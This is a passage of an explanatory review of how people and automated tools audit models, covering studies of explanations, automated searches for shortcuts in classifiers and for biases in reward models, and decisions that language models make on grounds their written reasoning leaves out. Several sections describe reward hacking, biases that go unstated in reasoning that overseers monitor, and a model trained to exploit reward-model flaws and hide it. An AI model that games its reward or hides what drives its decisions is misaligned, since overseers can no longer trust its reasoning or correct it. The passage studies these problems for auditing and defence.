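The extra rankings also made participants less certain. One said they no longer knew which ranking to trust, and another became less sure how important each feature was. Much of this information was already in the first notebook, which plotted every feature's individual scores, but it affected participants' confidence only when the researchers condensed it into rankings that visibly disagreed.

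Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this loss of confidence because they considered the first answers too simple. They are probably right, but they did not measure whether the later answers were more accurate. All participants also saw the single ranking first, so some discoveries may have come from spending more time with the same model. The most common complaint was that comparing four rankings would take too long in ordinary work. The study did not measure how long it would take, and practice might reduce the time.

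### Typical and unusual examples

People can also learn from examples instead of scores. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) report that, in a pilot study, their method for choosing prototypes (typical examples) and criticisms (unusual ones) helped people understand and reason about the data. According to *SAMOSA* (2025), participants classified most accurately when they saw both kinds. This supports using criticisms to learn how a dataset varies, and so perhaps to choose edge cases, but the pilot did not test whether criticisms help people find faults in a model.

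Training examples may be a viable alternative to heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen in which heatmaps were no more effective for users than showing them the most similar training images.

### Why the studies reach different results

Chen and colleagues' online workers had practised on the very fault they were looking for, while Kaur and colleagues' data scientists had to recognise it unprompted. The two results are closer than they look. If people who can't see the error toss a coin, 67.4% correct answers mean that about 35% could see it:

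0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67

Of the 11 data scientists, 4 (36%) noticed it. With such small groups the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that a little practice with a known fault can make up for a lack of expertise. Expertise still has some value, since the more experienced people in Kaur and colleagues' survey were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations.

Knowing about a fault isn't enough if the explanation displays it badly. In the 200-person study, the warning did not improve the ratings that SmoothGrad users gave. The studies of tables and images also differed in how many inputs people saw together, so they don't establish that explanations work for tables and fail for images. A scatter plot shows 1,000 SHAP values for age on the same axes, so an error at age 38 is easy to see. In the 54-person study, people saw a few heatmaps at a time and had to notice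 for themselves what these had in common. Nobody has tested the same people on both kinds of data with equally good summaries.

The questions also differed, as participants in Chen and colleagues' study said whether an error was present, while those in the dog-breed studies said whether they would recommend a model. Someone may notice that a classifier relies on the snow and still recommend it because its answers are right, so the ratings may understate how many people saw the problem. But the recommendation is the more relevant result for an organisation that wants to keep faulty models out of use.

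Idahl and colleagues object that such experiments also make explanations look more useful than they are, because participants often see only inputs that reveal the fault. To show the problem, they removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews and trained a model on the rest. The model did no better than guessing on test sentences with that word, but fewer than 3.3% of sentences contained it. Someone drawing sentences at random would need about 70 to have a 90% chance of seeing one with the word, and a single example would hardly reveal a pattern. Idahl and colleagues suggest clustering the explanations first, as SpRAy does, so that people see examples of each kind.

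All these experiments date from 2022 or earlier and tested people reading explanations without help from software. Software could probably catch some of what people miss, since Chen and colleagues' classifier was right every time with SHAP plots that misled people on a third of the questions. But the classifier had learned from many examples of this one error, and an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no such examples.

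## Automated audits of language models and reward models

Software can now do much of the searching that people find hard. A language model reads some inputs and proposes features in words, such as "the applicant mentions a religion". Another model edits hundreds of inputs to add or remove each feature. The software runs the model under audit on both versions of every input, and a statistical test pools the differences in output between the paired versions. This combines edge cases with aggregation, because each pair isolates one feature as far as possible and the average covers the whole task. The method averages the effects of interventions rather than attribution scores.

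### UNMASK and shortcuts in text classifiers

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applied this procedure to BERT and to RoBERTa, a 2019 successor with the same basic design. Both models had learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Their training set was MNLI, the source of the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests for.

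The software gives a language model small batches from 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and prompts it to propose surface patterns that have no logical bearing on the answer. Each proposal includes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any input. A second language model checks the code on examples and sends faulty code back for repair. The software then merges near-duplicate patterns if they also apply to mostly the same examples.

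Running the code on labelled examples shows which patterns are associated with a label. The odds of a label are the number of examples that have it divided by the number that don't, and

odds ratio = (odds of the label with the feature) / (odds of the label without it)

The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are. A feature passes if its association with the label is statistically significant, both on the initial data and on held-out data. The software drops features that occur in nearly every example of a class, since these may be part of what defines the class. It also drops features that predict the label poorly. For MNLI, it kept the ten best features.

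This describes only the data. To find features the model may rely on, the software looks at examples that contain a feature but don't have the label it usually accompanies. A model that relies on "never" should wrongly answer "contradiction" unusually often on these examples. Such errors don't prove that the model relies on the word, since the examples may have something else in common.

In the last step, GPT-4o rewrites inputs to remove the feature while keeping the correct answer the same. The Python code confirms that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, checks that the correct answer has not changed. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with the feedback. Each accepted pair gives a change in the probability of the associated label:

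Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited input) − *p*(label | original input)

A feature counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

| Task | Model | Features | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | BERT | 5 | 0 |
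| Film reviews (IMDb) | BERT | 8 | 0 |

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same data, but RoBERTa hardly responded to three contradiction features that BERT relied on. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10. An auditor who looked only at the data would have strongly suspected that the models used this combination.

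In the film reviews, the features were opinion words with average odds ratios of about 5, and removing them changed the probability by less than 1 point on average. But the edit has to preserve the correct answer, so an editor who deletes one word of praise presumably has to leave or add another. The result therefore shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words when the opinion stayed the same, though it may still have used them.

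The figure of nine for BERT may also overstate the number of separate shortcuts. Three of the ten features were versions of word overlap, and when several features occurred in one input, GPT-4o removed them together. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each measured effect is therefore an upper limit on that feature's own effect. Still, retraining BERT to discount the confirmed features raised its accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points.

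### Correcting for the number of tests

A program that proposes features easily will test many that have no effect, so chance findings are as much of a problem as in a search through many groups. The same remedy applies: the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each feature needs a *p*-value of 0.0005 or less, where the *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the feature has no effect.

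UNMASK uses the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for its associations. It sorts the *p*-values of all *m* tests from the smallest up, finds the largest *k* for which

*p*₍*ₖ*₎ ≤ 0.05 × *k* / *m*

and accepts the first *k* features. Suppose the four smallest of 100 *p*-values are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0014 and 0.03. Their limits are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015 and 0.002, so if no later value meets its limit, the procedure accepts three features. Bonferroni would accept one. In exchange, it only promises that false discoveries make up at most about 5% of the accepted features on average.

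The milder rule suits an early stage, where a false discovery does little harm because the edits will test it again. An auditor has more reason to be strict with the final list, since a developer may retrain a model based on it.

### Influences that the stated reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers sometimes monitor this text to see why a model made a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for features that change a model's decisions but are not cited in that reasoning as grounds for them. They call these features unverbalized biases, using "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or not.

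The audit covered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones now exist. Each model decided which of 1,336 job applicants to interview, which of 2,500 loan applications to approve and which of 1,500 students to admit to university. The loan and university applications were synthetic.

For each task, the software sorts the inputs into ten clusters and picks three from each. It gives these 30 inputs, without the target's answers, to OpenAI's o3, which lists features that might affect a decision. For each feature, o3 also writes instructions for adding it, removing it, and recognising when a piece of reasoning relies on it. A cheaper model makes the edits. The software then tests each feature on many more inputs, from 766 to 2,500 by the end, so almost all the evidence comes from inputs outside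 the original 30.

The audit drops a feature if the target's reasoning cites it as a basis for the decision in more than 30% of responses. It checks this first on the original inputs and later on the pairs where the decision flipped. It tests the remaining features using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. Runs usually tested between 30 and 190 features, so the *p*-value threshold for each feature ranged from about 0.0016 down to 0.0003.

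To save money, the software starts with 20 inputs per cluster and doubles the number at each stage. Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the early stages need stronger evidence. If α is the final level, *z* is the matching cut-off on a standard bell curve, Φ is the share of that curve below a given point, and *t* is the fraction of inputs used so far, the level at that stage is

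α*ₜ* = 2 × [1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*)]

With a final significance level of 0.001, a feature tested on half the inputs needs a *p*-value of about 0.000003 to count as significant. The software also stops testing a feature when simulations put its chance of reaching significance below 1%. Together the two rules cut the cost by about a third.

The audit found 52 effects, averaging 3.4 percentage points. Some of the larger ones were:

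| Task | Model | Edit | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Woman instead of man | +5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Add Spanish language skills | +4.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal instead of casual language | +4.4 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority ethnicity | +6.0 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Woman instead of man | +6.0 |

Every gender effect favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The 52 effects represent fewer than 52 distinct features, because o3 often proposed the same feature in several forms. For example, gender appears six times in hiring, through edits to pronouns, first names or explicit descriptions.

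A model can pass this audit by mentioning a feature that influences its decisions. Of 30 features that affected the other six models, 27 did not count as unverbalized biases in Grok 4.1 Fast. The effect was not significant for 17 of these, and Grok had mentioned the other ten. It often mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant, and the check counted that as citing it. The audit is therefore weak evidence of which model's decisions depend least on such features.

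### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin and colleagues describe an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assesses two versions of a loan application that differ only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejects one version, treating the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern, and approves the other, finding that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighs the same ratio. Neither response gives religion as a reason.

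Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 more approvals. The reported *p*-value is 9.15 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a McNemar statistic of about 24. Working backwards through the formula,

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 92² / (*b* + *c*) ≈ 24

so about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 221 in favour of the minority religion and 129 against it. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

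The 129 flips in the other direction are a reason not to rely on single examples. The models chose their words partly at random, and each version of an application got only one response, so some decisions would have flipped without any edit. The pair of responses about the debt ratio illustrates the pattern, but it can't show that religion decided that application. The surplus of 92 flips is evidence that religion affected decisions, because random flips should go both ways about equally often.

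An effect of this size is close to the limit of what the audit can find. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a typical correction, an effect must be about 4 to 5 points to have an 80% chance of detection. Most of the effects they report are smaller, so the audit has probably missed many others like them. Because the strict tests suppress borderline results, the number of reported effects is a lower bound. Arcuschin and colleagues say the same of the effect sizes, but this doesn't follow, because a test that can only just detect an effect tends to find it in samples where chance has made it look larger.

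Only 67% of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though all of them passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the intervals come from a method for two unrelated groups of applications, which ignores the pairing and so gives wider intervals than the data justify. For religion, the interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points.

### What a reward model is

A reward model gives a score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses where a person, or another model, has marked the better one. In the usual version, the difference between two scores determines the probability that the first response is better:

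P(*y*₁ better than *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. During later training, a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the language model learns to write whatever scores highly. If the reward model scores long answers higher regardless of content, the language model may learn to pad its answers. Exploiting a flaw in the score like this is called reward hacking.

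Preference data alone can suggest features that a reward model might rely on. In the safety part of the preference dataset RewardBench2, UNMASK's first stages found that apologetic refusals were associated with preferred responses, with an odds ratio of 161. But refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model in this analysis, so the figure does not show that apologetic refusal is a shortcut or that any reward model relies on it.

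Several known flaws in reward models persist despite years of work on them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found that they still favored length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Scores also depended on the order of answers and on the writing styles of particular language models.

### Searching for what raises the score

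Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, audited Skywork-V2-8B, which was then at the top of the RewardBench2 ranking. A language model looks at sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. Other models write pairs of responses that differ in one feature. The software calculates

*R* = average of [score with the feature − score without it]

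*J* = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the response with the feature

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge and stands in for human opinion. A feature counts as a bias if *R* is above 0 and *J* is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors it and the judge does not. The software keeps the most promising features, prompts a language model for variations on them, and repeats the process.

One line of variations began with a typing error in a single sampled response, on the topic of political opinions:

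| Step | Feature | *R* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

Few people would have thought to test for triple spaces, and the first two steps showed no sign of a problem. In total, 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics reached the final test on new prompts, and ten of them were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

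Another candidate was a short quotation from a named official in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favored made-up details in general, and tested this. Such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 15.6% of pairs. By the formula above, a lead of 2.52 means the reward model assigns the fabricated version a 93% chance of being better.

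Some preferences hold only for one kind of prompt. Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists in answers to requests for how-to guides, but not across a broad mix of prompts. An audit that averaged over all prompts would have missed this, just as averaging hides the two groups of online borrowers in the lender's model.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start from individual comparisons instead. They train a small language model to read two responses, one with a higher score than the other, and to name features that explain the difference. To test a feature, another model adds it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. The small model then trains on the results, with features that pass both tests as good examples and others as bad ones. For a reward model called FsfairX, the success rates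 in percent were:

| Source of the explanations | Adding | Removing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4 | 28.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| Small model (Qwen3-4B) before this training | 45.0 | 42.5 | 32.3 |
| Small model after this training | 65.3 | 58.6 | 48.4 |

The feedback clearly helped, but more than half of the final explanations still failed at least one test. Passing both tests is also only modest evidence, because if any movement in the right direction counts as a success, edits that moved scores at random would pass both about a quarter of the time. Showing that a feature drives the model therefore still requires pooling results over many comparisons.

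From 50 comparisons scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six features that might invite reward hacking:

- padding with extra explanation
- polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own details
- adding neighbouring topics
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The example for decisive wording changes only one word, from "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy".

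They then added these features to the worse response in each training pair and retrained the reward model to still prefer the better one. Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the features accounts for only about 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

Other methods start from known features. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to recognise attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy inside a reward model, then adjusts the model's final layer to depend on them less. On comparisons where style conflicts with what people preferred, the adjustment raised the rate at which RM-Mistral-7B picked the preferred response from 20.3% to 56.1%. The method does not require retraining the reward model. However, a fixed list of attributes would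 not have uncovered triple spaces.

A reward model's reliance on surface features such as formatting can also change during training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) neutralises these features in the better response of each training pair, measures how much the score difference changes, and gives less weight to pairs where it changes a lot. The reward model's accuracy on one benchmark was 69.0% with ordinary training, 66.4% when the measurements were made once before training, and 73.1% when they were repeated throughout. An audit of an early version may therefore poorly reflect what the finished model relies on.

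### Goblins at OpenAI

A similar comparison helped OpenAI trace the source of ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that later models used it even more. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI removed this signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also tended to use them.

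The comparison used outputs as they occurred, not edited pairs. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the word itself raised the score. Users and employees noticed the problem before the systematic comparison was run. The habit also appeared outside the Nerdy setting, so searching only where the reward applied would have underestimated how far it had spread.

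### SHAP values for internal features

An auditor could look for features inside the target model instead of asking a language model for proposals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP values show which of these features matter.

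They used GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and 32,768 features from one of its layers. They trained simple classifiers on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and calculated SHAP values for the classifiers' outputs. Then they changed single features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. For the more flexible classifier, SHAP's correlation was 0.28 with the size of the effects and −0.16 (not significantly different from zero) with their direction. This supports Katakam's warning that methods can agree and all be wrong.

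A further test used pairs of sentences with a known difference. The researchers either added an opinion clause to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only opinion word. They then measured how well the scores identified the internal features whose activity had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP reached 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. A simpler explanation may be that most of these features are inactive in most sentences, so a feature that becomes inactive is close to its average, and SHAP values measure the difference from the average. In either case, an auditor who wants to know how the absence of something affects an output should compare two inputs instead of explaining one.

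Among active features, SHAP values from a single sentence predicted the direction of an effect better than values averaged over 2,000 sentences. The averaged values predicted the size of an effect better with the flexible classifier.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the SHAP values explain the added classifiers, while the interventions act on GPT-2. A classifier can use a feature that GPT-2 does not use to choose the next word. The study also covers only one small, old model and one task. But Wang and colleagues report that their first attempts to find reward-model biases with sparse autoencoders were less fruitful than asking a language model.

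### Faulty edits and shared blind spots

The results of an automated audit depend on the edits made to the inputs, and the language models that write these edits often change more than they should. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model inspect the edits, and it rejected 42% of the proposed features because their edits also changed something else. Some odd edits still passed this check, such as one that gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant named Miguel Garcia. The audited model might have reacted to the unusual combination rather than to the religion.

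In UNMASK, people checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct answer. If the other six changed the answer and the classifier responded to the change, they alone could lower the average probability by up to 6 points. The threshold for confirming a feature is 3 points, so these edits could account for an effect just above the threshold, but not for a large one.

Wang and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rewrite the responses, and required the effect to hold across these editors. This protects against the habits of any one editor, but not against changes that all of them make, such as smoother prose.

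An audit also can't test features that the proposer doesn't suggest. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, its features covered six of the eight demographic groups that people had annotated, but missed the words for men and women. Simple word statistics did far worse, with only insults in the top ten. UNMASK also has a built-in limit, because features such as irony or topic are hard to express as a line of code.

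Proposers and targets have often been trained on much the same text, so a proposer may treat the features a target relies on as normal and fail to suggest them. The judge in the reward-model audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, creates a similar problem. If it shares a preference with the reward model, *J* rises above 0.5 and the feature no longer counts as a bias, even if many people would object to it. Wang and colleagues give the proposer the target's outputs, which makes the search depend less on what the proposer learned in training. People can also add their own proposals.

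Researchers can roughly estimate how much an audit misses by planting biases for it to find. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour 20 features, and their software detected 34 of the 40 planted biases. It missed the other six because it wrongly concluded that the model's reasoning had mentioned the feature. Wang and colleagues raised a reward model's scores for responses with simple features, such as opening with "Sure". The proposer usually noticed a feature that was present in a fair share of the sampled responses and absent from a fair share, but tended to miss features that were very rare or nearly universal.

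These biases were simple, and the target was only instructed not to reveal them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test by releasing a language model trained to exploit the flaws of reward models and conceal that it does so. Auditors can try their methods on this model and compare their findings with what its makers trained into it.
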